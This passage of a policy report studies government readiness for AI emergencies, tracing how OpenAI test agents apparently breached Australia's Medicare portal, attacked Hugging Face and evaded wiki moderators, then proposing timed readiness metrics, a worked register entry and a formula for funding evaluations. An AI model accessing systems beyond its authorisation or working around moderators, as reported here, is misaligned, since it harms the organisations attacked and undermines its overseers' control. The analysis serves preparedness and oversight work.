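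| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to report the breach. This counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, and the actual gap was just under 83 days. The delay until the portal went offline breaks down as follows:

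| Stage | Length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | 61% |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | 33% |
| From the email to taking the portal offline | 5 days and 15 hours | 6% |

The weakness remained open to any other attacker throughout those 88 days.

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its earlier tests. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said OpenAI had delayed after 12 August because it wanted to understand the facts first, and accepted that it should have shared partial information sooner.

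Kwon also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people (Dar, 2026, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*). More senior contacts were available. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

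Government staff checked the inbox once a day, so the email went unread for 35 hours. They found it on a Friday afternoon and began to verify it on Monday. They then rated the incident as "low" impact, which fairly described the damage but not the cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the incident was believed to be the first known breach of a government system by rogue AI agents. A trigger based on the cause would have escalated the case as soon as staff confirmed the email was genuine, however little the agent had taken.

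No one brought in the AI Safety Institute until an aide to the minister asked about it on 19 September. The agency's security chief replied that staff had focused on verifying the breach and limiting the damage. The aide suggested contacting the institute because people would later ask when it had been told.

In an earlier audit, the Australian National Audit Office made ten recommendations about how Services Australia handled cyber incidents, and the agency accepted all of them. Information Age reported that the auditors considered the agency's arrangements only "partly effective".

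### What Australia decided

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It did not publish the review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited national security as the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot see how the reviewers explained the government's own delays.

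Australia's government plans to create a regulator that could penalise AI companies that fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the protections will be part of a bill due in 2027. Until then, companies can largely decide for themselves whether to report incidents.

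The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. Another is that officials explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The threat of prosecution could make companies reluctant to report their own mistakes, but the reviewers also suggested protecting those who disclose incidents and near misses, which would help offset this.

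OpenAI has already started responding faster without a new law. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company started monitoring its models in real time during tests and told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. But it was under intense public scrutiny then, and may slow down once the attention passes.

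### The four events compared with a register

| Register field | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger threshold | None agreed in advance; Anthropic's announcement prompted action | OpenAI's own Critical level | Hugging Face's detection of the attack | The "low" rating delayed escalation |
| Lead owner | AISI for testing; the Treasury moved first in the US | Unclear | Unclear, although the FBI and White House knew | Services Australia by default |
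| First 24 hours | The Treasury secretary met bank leaders | Unclear | Hugging Face defended itself | Nobody read the email |
| First week | AISI published its results within the month | Unclear | OpenAI had not yet identified its agents | The portal went offline on the sixth day |
| What a readiness metric could measure | Days needed to test a new version | Days between a warning and a government test result | Days a developer needs to trace its own agents | Hours an agency needs to open and check a warning |

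A register would have helped most with the delays after a warning arrived. Under the illustrative schedule for the first 24 hours, Services Australia would have confirmed receipt of OpenAI's email within an hour and verified the claim by hour 10. It could then have taken the portal offline that day, more than four days earlier than it did, and the AI Safety Institute would have found out roughly eight days sooner. The time saved is a small part of the 88 days, but it could decide the outcome of a faster attack. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a software weakness and its exploitation had fallen to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics.

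A register could also have prompted Australia to ask questions sooner. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked another organisation. An entry for uncontrolled AI agents abroad could have included instructions to ask OpenAI that day whether any agents had reached Australian systems, and to request immediate notice if it later found that any had. OpenAI did not yet know about the Medicare breach and could have ignored the request, but the request might have led it to tell Australia in mid-August instead of September.

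A legal duty to report would have been a more reliable way to shorten those 29 days. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the report forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14. But many existing duties, including California's, would probably not cover a breach that caused so little harm, so the law would need to cover unauthorised access by an AI agent regardless of the damage. A similar duty would have made little difference to how quickly the public learned about the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after identifying its agents. But if the duty had also covered near misses, the government might have heard about the earlier warning signs.

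Only better detection could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, or the nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack until its source was identified. A government can require developers to monitor their agents during tests as closely as they monitor their public products. It can also monitor its own systems better, so that it does not depend on the attacking agent's developer for the first warning.

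The two new models were detected before release, and the problem was how to use the time in between. With a register, officials could have known whom to warn and which tests to run after the April and August announcements. A register would not have given the United States a classified testing framework in April, because someone still had to build one.

### How far four cases can be generalised

These four events are not a representative sample. They became prominent because somebody disclosed them and journalists took an interest. Three involve OpenAI and none involves an open-weight model, so averaging the times cannot predict how quickly governments would learn of the next incident.

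Companies may catch some agents within minutes without attracting public attention, in which case these four incidents make detection look slower than it usually is. Other incidents may go unnoticed for years. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, and it was still searching its records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says the search went back to November 2025.

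Outside researchers found another case that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose. Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents had been using a German wiki and that one posted a workaround when moderators began deleting their pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers took this as evidence that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If they were right, OpenAI knew weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had misused an outside website, and a duty to report near misses could have given governments an earlier warning.

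## Readiness metrics and a complete worked entry

OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for 35 hours, which outsiders know only because parliament later received the messages. A readiness metric gives officials that kind of figure before a crisis, while they can still shorten the delay. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, raters judged whether a government could carry out a response in time, whereas a readiness metric requires somebody to try the response.

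Planners can measure inputs, performance or outcomes. Inputs are what a government has, such as trained staff, a budget or an agreement that gives AISI access to a developer's models. Performance is how well it can use them, such as how many hours AISI needs to obtain a model and check a claim about it. Outcomes are the effects on everyone else, such as how many companies attackers break into over the following month.

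Outcomes matter most, but they are hard to use as a test. Serious AI events are rare, and a month without break-ins could mean that the response worked or that nobody attacked. Inputs are easy to count but only loosely related to readiness. The UK Government (2026), for example, reports that it has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, but that figure doesn't show whether a duty officer could reach AISI on a Saturday night. Most of a register's metrics should therefore measure performance.

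### Why a plan is weak evidence of readiness

Services Australia would have passed a yes-or-no check, because it had an inbox for security warnings. Britain would have passed a similar check on pandemics, since it had a strategy from 2011. Both had weaknesses in steps that nobody had properly tested.

Health researchers drew the same lesson from COVID-19. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) argue that two measures of countries' preparedness, the Joint External Evaluation and the Global Health Security Index, assess static capacity rather than how systems work under real conditions. When they reviewed real outbreaks, they found causes of delay that the Joint External Evaluation does not cover.

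The absence of a plan is more informative. If nobody has decided who will warn the electricity companies, the warning will probably be late. Planners should therefore keep the yes-or-no checks, but only to decide which steps are ready for a timed test.

### Official measures in the United States and Britain

The most detailed official model is the Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007). It is based on the 15 National Planning Scenarios and covers 37 capabilities, from preventing attacks to recovering from disasters, 21 of which concern response. For each capability, it lists preparedness measures, which are mostly yes-or-no questions, and performance measures, many of which specify times.

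| Response capability | Example of a preparedness measure | Example of a performance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation and sheltering | Do plans set out who has authority to order an evacuation? | People receive an order to shelter within 15 minutes |
| Running an emergency operations centre | Are procedures for activating the centre in place? | The centre is fully staffed within 2 hours |
| Managing an incident on site | Have 90% of command staff had training in how the command system applies locally? | Someone takes command within 5 minutes of the first unit's arrival |

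Another measure gives an operations centre 30 minutes to consult decision-makers once staff recognise the need. An AI register could copy this measure almost unchanged. But none of the 37 capabilities concerns AI, and the closest of the 15 scenarios is a major cyber attack, so the department had no reason to measure how quickly anyone could verify a claim about a model.

The department stressed that its measures were guides for planning and exercises, "not standards". In 2006 Congress had told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to develop clear, quantifiable metrics. Jenkins (2011), in *Measuring Disaster Preparedness*, testified for GAO that FEMA still had not finished setting measurable targets for cities of different sizes. By then Congress had appropriated more than $34 billion for preparedness grants. FEMA had also abandoned two programmes for measuring capabilities, one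 because it could not establish the metrics and the other because states could not always supply accurate data.

GAO later credited FEMA with some progress. Newer guidance (FEMA, 2020) gives communities standard wording for their targets, so that they can record their current capabilities and gaps in comparable numbers. But in a report based on 2023 data, FEMA still listed cybersecurity among four areas that emergency managers found difficult.

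Britain's closest equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the government could handle the reasonable worst-case scenarios it plans for. In the 2026 assessment, officials held sessions on all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated red team also challenged the results and looked for weaknesses. This is an improvement because departments may be too generous when they assess themselves.

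The government says it is addressing the "systemic findings", but its July report on the Resilience Action Plan does not give those findings or list the 23 capabilities. Readers therefore can't tell whether any of them covers AI. The report discusses AI only as a longer-term challenge to the economy, jobs and social trust, with deepfakes as an example. If officials planned for AI only in this way, the assessment may have covered a power cut caused by an AI model but not verifying or containing the model.

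Two other British projects could help. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office piloted a programme in which outside experts scrutinise plans for the most severe crises. It also planned in 2026 to pilot an index of cyber resilience across critical infrastructure, which could show ministers which sectors to protect first.

### The 7-1-7 target

Public health officials have a simpler system of timed metrics, called 7-1-7. They aim to detect each suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification:

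1. Start an investigation or send a team.
2. Analyse the outbreak and assess the risk.
3. Confirm the cause in a laboratory.
4. Treat patients and control infection in health facilities.
5. Begin countermeasures in affected communities.
6. Inform and involve the public.
7. Set up a way to coordinate the response.

Each date has a definition. Detection, for example, is the date anyone first records the event in any system. The response is complete only when officials have finished the last action that applies, because counting it as complete at the first action can make a government look much better prepared than it is. Bochner and colleagues found that officials started at least one action within a day of notification in 80% of the outbreaks they studied, but completed all the actions within seven days in only 49%.

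*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applied the target to a much larger set of events in Thailand.

| | Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
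| Early response completed within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% |

The two columns don't allow a fair comparison between countries. Officials in the first five countries chose which outbreaks to review, partly based on whether data were available, while Thailand assessed all eligible events in a national database.

Thailand's results show how small failures add up. If timeliness at each stage were independent, on-time rates of 85%, 73% and 83% would give a 52% chance of meeting all three targets, close to the actual figure of 50%. Under the same assumption, an AI response with six critical steps, each with a 90% chance of being on time, would have only about a 53% chance of completing them all on time.

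The average can also hide a place where the system always fails. About 3% of the Thai events occurred in hotels, and none of those met the full target. Officials testing an AI response should report results for nights and weekends separately from those for office hours.

Thai law requires people to report the most dangerous diseases within three hours. Officials were notified of 95% of these on time, but only 71% were detected on time, which was worse than average. People may also report Ebola quickly because it is frightening, so the law may not be the only reason for the fast reporting. Still, the pattern fits the Medicare breach, in which a reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI had found the problem.

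Recording dates also helps officials find the cause of a delay. In one Thai health region, a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp went undetected for too long because charity staff were contacting local health officials through the wrong channel. Higher authorities then introduced rules for sharing data. OpenAI made a similar mistake by using a public tips inbox, and a drill could have exposed it.

There is less evidence that 7-1-7 makes responses faster. In South Sudan, record-keeping improved after officials adopted it. According to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, officials had all the necessary dates for two of the nine outbreaks assessed from before adoption and seven of the nine from after it. But some of the earlier outbreaks were up to ten years old, so their records would have been harder to find in any case.

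### Eight metrics for an AI emergency

An AI register can keep the structure of 7-1-7, but most of its targets need to be set in hours. The targets below are illustrative and follow the first-day schedule described earlier. The clock for each target except notification starts when the government receives the report.

| Metric | Target | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Notification:** time from the developer's first record of a result to the government's receipt of it | 24 hours | Compare the developer's logs with the government's |
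| **Receipt:** time until a duty officer phones the developer | 60 minutes | Send an unannounced message at night or at a weekend |
| **Evidence:** time until the developer has saved the logs and the model version | 3 hours | Ask for the logs of a test run chosen at random |
| **Verification:** time until AISI gives a written finding | 10 hours | Have AISI check a real model, sometimes against a false claim |
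| **Lead:** time until a confirmed lead records its first decision | 12 hours | Call senior officials without warning |
| **Warning:** share of listed organisations in which a person confirms having read the warning | 90% by hour 16 | Send a drill message that asks a question about its contents |
| **Release:** time until the developer agrees in writing to a delay, or ministers decide not to seek one | 24 hours | Negotiate with the developer's real lawyers over a fictional model |
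| **Protection:** share of listed organisations that have fixed the weakness | 95% within 30 days | Have outside testers check a random sample |

The first seven metrics measure performance. Protection comes closest to an outcome, because an organisation that has fixed the weakness is harder to attack. If ministers want a summary as short as 7-1-7, they could use notification, verification and warning.

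A register should also count a missing time as a failure. When Bochner and colleagues had no date for one of the seven actions, they used the latest date they did have, so a response could look faster if its slowest action went unrecorded. Officials can adapt the form in *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a Ugandan review, on which reviewers give the date of each step and explain how they determined it.

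One successful drill is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that works only 70% of the time would still pass three drills in a row about a third of the time. Officials could test the phone call every month, since it costs almost nothing, and run the full sequence twice a year.

### A worked entry

The following entry is an illustration and not government policy. The bodies are real, but the scenario, roles and deadlines are suggestions.

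| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Before release, a model completes a simulated attack on an electricity company's network, from the first break-in to control of the equipment. No earlier model could finish it. |
| Trigger threshold | A developer, AISI or a whistleblower credibly reports one complete attack in which testers gave the model no passwords or hints. This starts a watch. |
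| Confirmation rule | AISI checks the transcript and runs ten attempts on the same version. One complete attack confirms the claim. If there are none, or AISI can't finish by hour 10, officials treat the claim as plausible. AISI rejects it only after finding an error in the original test. Tampering with the scoring does not count as success, but AISI reports it separately. |
| Indicative lead owner | The science department. The Cabinet Office can transfer the lead to the energy department if a real attack begins. |
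| Supporting bodies | AISI for technical advice, the Cabinet Office for coordination, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for warnings, and the energy department, the regulator Ofgem and the National Energy System Operator for contact with the industry |
| Readiness metrics | The eight above, with the date and result of the last test |
| Stand-down condition | 95% of the listed companies have fixed the weaknesses that the model exploited, and AISI has confirmed that the developer's safeguards block the attack. |
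| Review date | 31 March 2027, or sooner if a second model completes the attack or a drill fails |

The confirmation rule is designed to prevent a claim from being rejected too readily. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten of AISI's attempts about 35% of the time, so ten failures do not show that the original result was wrong.

Choosing the lead department requires judgement. A UK Parliament committee examining the National Security Strategy found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the security minister, Angela Eagle, opposed creating a separate emergency agency because departments know their own sectors best. Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office said that his department now shares ownership of catastrophic risks. By the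 same logic, the science department would lead here because no electricity company has yet been attacked, and the Cabinet Office could change the lead if one was.

The supporting bodies have already worked together. In June 2026 the energy department, Ofgem, the system operator and the NCSC launched a joint cyber security strategy for the energy sector.

#### First 24 hours

| By hour | Action | Who acts | Authority |
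|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone the developer on a number already on file | Cabinet Office duty officer | No special power needed |
| 3 | Save the logs and the model version | Developer | Access agreement |
| 10 | Check the transcript and run ten attempts | AISI | Access agreement |
| 12 | Confirm the lead and set the alert level | Science department and Cabinet Office | Lead-department system |
| 16 | Warn 20 electricity companies in confidence | NCSC | No special power needed |
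| 24 | Ask the developer to delay release | Science department | Voluntary |

The last row is voluntary because ministers would struggle to use the Civil Contingencies Act after a test result alone. The government's review of that act is due to report in March 2027, so the entry is due for review at the end of that month.

#### First week

| Day | Action | Who acts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brief allies on the technical facts | Foreign Office and AISI | Which allies need to protect their own networks? |
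| 2–4 | Run 100 attempts with different tools | AISI | Should the alert level change? |
| 2–5 | Run the test on other leading models, including open-weight ones | AISI | Would a delay give companies useful time? |
| 2–7 | Find out which companies have the same weaknesses as the simulated network | NCSC and energy department | Who needs outside help? |
| By 5 | Brief a closed parliamentary committee | Science department | What can ministers make public? |
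| By 7 | Review the delay and the stand-down condition | Ministers | Should they ask the developer to extend the delay? |

### Scoring the entry against an exercise

*A Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of Target Capabilities*, by von Winterfeldt and Mayank, is a precedent for scoring a whole list of capabilities against one scenario. It describes their qualitative assessment of all 37 American target capabilities against a terrorist bomb attack. With times from an exercise, officials can also see which delays caused others.

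In this invented exercise, the developer's message reaches the duty staff without warning at 5 p.m. on a Friday. Unlike in a tabletop exercise, everyone has to actually make the calls and run the tests.

| Metric | Target | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 24 hours | 20 hours | Yes |
| Receipt | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | Yes |
| Evidence | 3 hours | 2.5 hours | Yes |
| Verification | 10 hours | 23 hours | No |
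| Lead | 12 hours | 25 hours | No |
| Warning | 18 of 20 companies by hour 16 | None by hour 16; 19 by hour 30 | No |
| Release | 24 hours | 31 hours | No |
| Protection | 95% within 30 days | Not tested | – |

The log shows the causes of the four failures. AISI asked for the model in the first hour but had no access agreement, and the developer's lawyers took until hour 17 to approve one. The ten attempts then took six hours. Officials waited for AISI's finding and met two hours after receiving it. The NCSC spent three hours writing the warning, and 19 companies replied within another two hours. Six hours after the meeting, the developer agreed to delay release.

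Officials can decide what to fix first by recalculating the log with one delay removed at a time. The table gives the hour each step would have finished if everything else had taken as long as before.

| Step and target | Actual result | Officials meet at hour 12 without waiting for AISI | AISI gets access at hour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, hour 10 | 23 | 23 | 8 |
| Lead, hour 12 | 25 | 12 | 10 |
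| Warning, hour 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| Release, hour 24 | 31 | 18 | 16 |

The government should fix AISI's access first, because that change alone would have brought all four steps within their targets. Officials should also fix the late meeting immediately, because meeting on time would have cost nothing and the first-day schedule already required it. But if they had fixed only the meeting time, the warning would still have been an hour late, and the NCSC would have sent it before anyone had checked the claim.

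AISI might then have to sign access agreements with the leading developers by the end of January, and a different duty team would repeat the exercise in February. Even with early access, the warning would beat its target by only an hour, so the NCSC should also write a template.

### When departments work to the metric

Once ministers start asking about a number, departments have a reason to improve the number without improving the response. AISI could meet its ten-hour target by calling every claim plausible. The NCSC could send companies a warning too vague to act on, and a developer could delay recording an alarming result so that the notification clock starts later.

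It would have been hard to tell whether American officials did this deliberately, and the record doesn't show that they did. Jenkins reported that states' accounts of their own preparedness were open to interpretation and difficult to compare. FEMA treated the target capabilities as a planning tool, not as requirements. This gave states less reason to exaggerate but left FEMA without a firm basis for deciding where preparedness money was most needed.

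The choice of metric can create the same problem internationally. According to Watakulsin and colleagues, the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, counts how many countries have applied 7-1-7. A country could be counted even if it missed all three targets.

Independent checks would help detect false records. In Thailand, specialists normally check a random sample of at least a quarter of the recorded events. Suppose a department records 40 response times and falsifies four of them. An auditor who checked ten at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one false record. A government that runs only a few AI drills a year should check every record, since a small sample could easily miss a false one.

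Officials should measure accuracy as well as speed. In some drills, the developer's claim should be false, and AISI should pass only if it finds the error. After a warning, the NCSC could ask the companies which systems they would check first, and count only the companies that gave a useful answer. People outside the responsible departments should choose the time of each drill and change the details, so that staff can't prepare for one familiar exercise.

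Real warnings should go into the same log as the drills. If a duty officer phones back within an hour in every drill but takes two days to answer a real email, the drills are testing the wrong thing.

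## Using a register to decide which AI evaluations to fund

In the invented exercise, AISI already had a suitable test and lacked only access to the model. For other triggers, nobody has built a good test yet, and a government can't pay to develop all the missing tests at once. A register helps it choose, because an evaluation is worth public money to the extent that its result could fire or clear a trigger and so change what the government does.

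Suppose the science department can afford to test either how well models translate poetry or whether they can break into an electricity company's network, but not both. It should fund the network test, which could lead the NCSC to warn 20 companies or, if a developer had raised the alarm by mistake, let ministers stop negotiating over the release date. The poetry test might interest researchers, but no entry in the register depends on the result.

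Even a relevant evaluation is worth little if decision-makers ignore the result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it in June 2026, but that the results had little influence on the decision. A rule requiring the Commerce Department to consider CAISI's findings would have cost almost nothing and might have given the results more influence, which a better test would not have done.

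### Finding triggers that nobody can measure

To find the gaps, planners can go through the triggers in the register and ask four questions about each:

1. Does a test or other measurement exist?
2. Is it precise enough to show which side of the threshold a model is on?
3. Can the government get a result before it has to act?
4. Does it have a right to the data?

A "no" to any of these shows what the government needs to fix. The triggers below are illustrative.

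| Trigger | What is missing | What the government could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes a simulated attack on a company's network | Harder simulations, because the newest models have outgrown AISI's | New practice networks with active defenders |
| A model can do coding tasks that take people more than 24 hours | Precision, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Longer tasks that are harder to cheat on |
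| A foreign model contains a hidden backdoor | A reliable method of finding one | Research |
| A model gives useful help with a biological weapon | Test questions based on secret knowledge | Joint work with laboratories that hold classified data |
| AI systems do most of a developer's research | The developer's internal records | Staff to analyse the records, once the government has access |
| AI displaces workers faster than an agreed rate | Up-to-date employment data | Faster labour-market statistics |

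Funders would have to support research on backdoor evaluations before anyone could offer a finished test. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls building such evaluations an open research problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants American research funders to make the science of evaluations a core priority, partly to make the methods more rigorous.

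Nobody can measure the last two triggers by testing a released model. In an August 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, IFP lists what outsiders would need to know, including how often people review the AI's work and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Companies do not have to disclose most of this. For job losses, RAND drew on 26 games about AI's economic and social effects to recommend monitoring the labour market in real time and starting emergency fiscal measures when displacement passes a threshold. A statistics office could do this monitoring better than AISI.

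A government also has to keep paying for tests after it has built them. In its cost estimate for the American centre, IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. Hacking tests may not last that long, since the newest models had outgrown AISI's by May 2026. Running the tests also takes work, because evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

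Some purchases can't wait until a trigger fires. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a larger American centre, points out that highly secure computing facilities take a long time to build. If the government started building one only when a developer reported a dangerous model, it would finish too late to use the facility for that model.

### Calculating what an evaluation is worth

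Planners can put a rough yearly value on an evaluation with this formula:

Yearly value = (chance of the scenario × gain in the chance of a timely response × loss avoided) − (chance of no scenario × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

Take the electricity test, with invented figures. There is a 10% chance each year that criminals get hold of a model that can attack power companies. Without the test, the government has a 40% chance of responding in time, and with it the chance rises to 70%. A timely response avoids £2 billion in losses. The expected benefit is:

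0.10 × (0.70 − 0.40) × £2 billion = £60 million a year

In the other 90% of years, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Each one costs £100 million, because businesses lose the use of a harmless model and companies hurry to fix systems that were not in danger. The expected cost is:

0.90 × 0.05 × £100 million = £4.5 million a year

That leaves £55.5 million a year before the cost of the evaluation. If AISI could build and run the test for £5 million a year, the net benefit would be £50.5 million a year.

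This version assumes no false alarms without the test, but ministers who couldn't check a developer's warning might overreact to it. Suppose they would restrict a harmless model in 10% of the years when nothing was wrong, and the test cuts this to 5%. The £4.5 million then becomes a saving, and the value rises to £64.5 million. An evaluation can therefore be worth funding just because it often clears triggers.

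Planners should also avoid counting the same benefit twice. If AISI already has the electricity test, a second test that would raise the chance of a timely response from 70% to 75% adds only £10 million in benefit, even if it is just as good as the first.

### How uncertain the answer is

Nobody knows the true value of any of these inputs. The table changes them and leaves out the evaluation's own cost.

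| Change from the original example | Yearly value |
|---|---|
| None | £55.5 million |
| Chance of the scenario is 1% instead of 10% | £1 million |
| Chance of a timely response rises only to 45% | £5.5 million |
| Loss avoided is £200 million | £1.5 million |
| Loss avoided is £20 billion | £595.5 million |
| False-alarm rate is 30% | £33 million |
| Each false alarm costs £1 billion | £15 million |
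| Pessimistic on several: 3% chance, 10-point gain, £1 billion loss, 10% false alarms | −£6.7 million |
| Optimistic on several: 20% chance, 40-point gain, £5 billion loss, 2% false alarms | £398.4 million |

Two reasonable officials could therefore disagree about whether the test loses money or is worth hundreds of millions. Their likelihood estimates alone could account for much of the gap, since the House of Lords committee found that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. A department that wanted a bigger budget could easily choose inputs that justified it.

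It is often easier to work out how likely the scenario would have to be for the evaluation to pay for itself. If the electricity test costs £5 million and the other inputs keep their original values, it breaks even when the chance of the scenario is about 1.7% a year. Officials don't need to agree on whether the chance is 5% or 20%, because the test is worth funding either way. They need to look more closely only if some of them think the chance is around 1% or 2%.

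Very severe scenarios need separate treatment. If officials estimated that an AI catastrophe had a 0.1% chance of happening and would cost £1 trillion, a test with the same 30-point gain would be worth £300 million a year before subtracting the cost of false alarms, and would outrank almost everything else. That result depends on a probability that nobody can check. A government could divide its budget by severity first and use the formula only to compare tests within each group, so that it doesn't spend everything on either the worst scenarios or the everyday ones.

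Of the inputs, officials can most easily improve the estimate of how much a test raises the chance of a timely response, because drills provide some evidence about it. If AISI reports a danger in time but ministers meet too late in half the drills, the electricity test's gain might be 15 percentage points instead of 30, halving its benefit to £30 million. Extra money could then be better spent on practising the meeting than on improving the test.

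### The 2009 bank stress test

American regulators have previously used a scenario test to set a dollar amount. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, they tested the 19 largest US bank holding companies against a recession deeper than most forecasters expected. In this scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22%, and unemployment averaged 8.9% that year and 10.3% the next.

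The banks estimated their losses under these conditions, and supervisors checked and adjusted the estimates. The supervisors then compared the capital each bank would have left with the minimum they wanted it to hold at the end of 2010, and the bank had to raise any shortfall. According to the Federal Reserve's results, published on 7 May 2009, the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten of them needed $185 billion more capital, based on their position at the end of 2008. By May, steps such as selling assets had closed most of that gap, leaving $74.6 billion to raise. The banks had six months to raise it, and the Treasury was ready to provide capital if investors wouldn't.

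AI planners could follow the same order, setting the scenario first, then measuring the shortfall and working out the cost of closing it. Suppose a drill shows that AISI can make only ten attempts at a test on the first day, and officials decide that they need 100. Engineers can estimate the extra staff and computing power required, so the finance ministry can see how much it would cost to close that particular shortfall.

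The comparison is weaker in other respects. Supervisors had decades of data on how loans perform in recessions, and a dollar of new capital covers a dollar of losses, but nobody knows how many hours an extra £1 million for AISI would gain in a crisis. Even with good data, the regulators' scenario was too mild on unemployment, which averaged 9.3% in 2009, and AI planners should expect larger errors.

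### What governments spend, and why

Public evaluation bodies have very different budgets, and the figures do not all cover the same thing.

| Body | Latest funding | Kind of funding |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | $88 million for the 2026 financial year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Continuing support, plus new money over an unclear period |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million for 2026, or about $15 million with a loan | Yearly appropriation and temporary loan |
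| EU AI Office | About $54 million | One-off sum to begin operations |

The figures for the EU and for AISI's 2026 budget come from CNAS's November 2025 comparison. The EU figure dates from 2024, so it doesn't show the AI Office's current annual spending.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the new British money is meant to keep the UK "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks" through testing and research. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that ministers argued in the Budget that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement to the year's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, and notes that organisations around the world had shut down websites two days earlier because AI models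 had found serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language. These are good reasons to spend more on AI security, but they don't explain why AISI needs £120 million rather than £60 million or £240 million.

American officials have been more specific about the work they want. The president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for the centre, of which $16 million would expand rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, told Congress that the centre needed more resources to recruit experts who could earn much more in industry (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). CNAS found that the best-paid evaluation job in one NIST budget plan paid $164,000 a year, while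 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a similar role.

Congress has not settled the amount. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* listed $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the centre. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, described the wider spending talks as deadlocked on 20 November. Shortly before the 11 December deadline, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that there was still no agreement on the totals.

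A separate bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. According to FedScoop, its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could know exactly what the centre would need. With a costed register, he could have shown which triggers the centre could test for $20 million and which it would have to leave out, although the register would not have produced an exact figure.

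### What outside experts recommend

CNAS recommends $59.2 million a year for the American centre. This would include $34.2 million for staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The 100 staff would include ten cyber experts, ten biology experts, ten people to monitor Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and 20 general evaluation and AI scientists.

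IFP's estimate is higher, at $84 million for 184 staff. IFP estimated the cost of each task that the AI Action Plan gives the centre, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the tests. A limited version that skipped many secondary tasks would cost $26 million, close to what the president requested.

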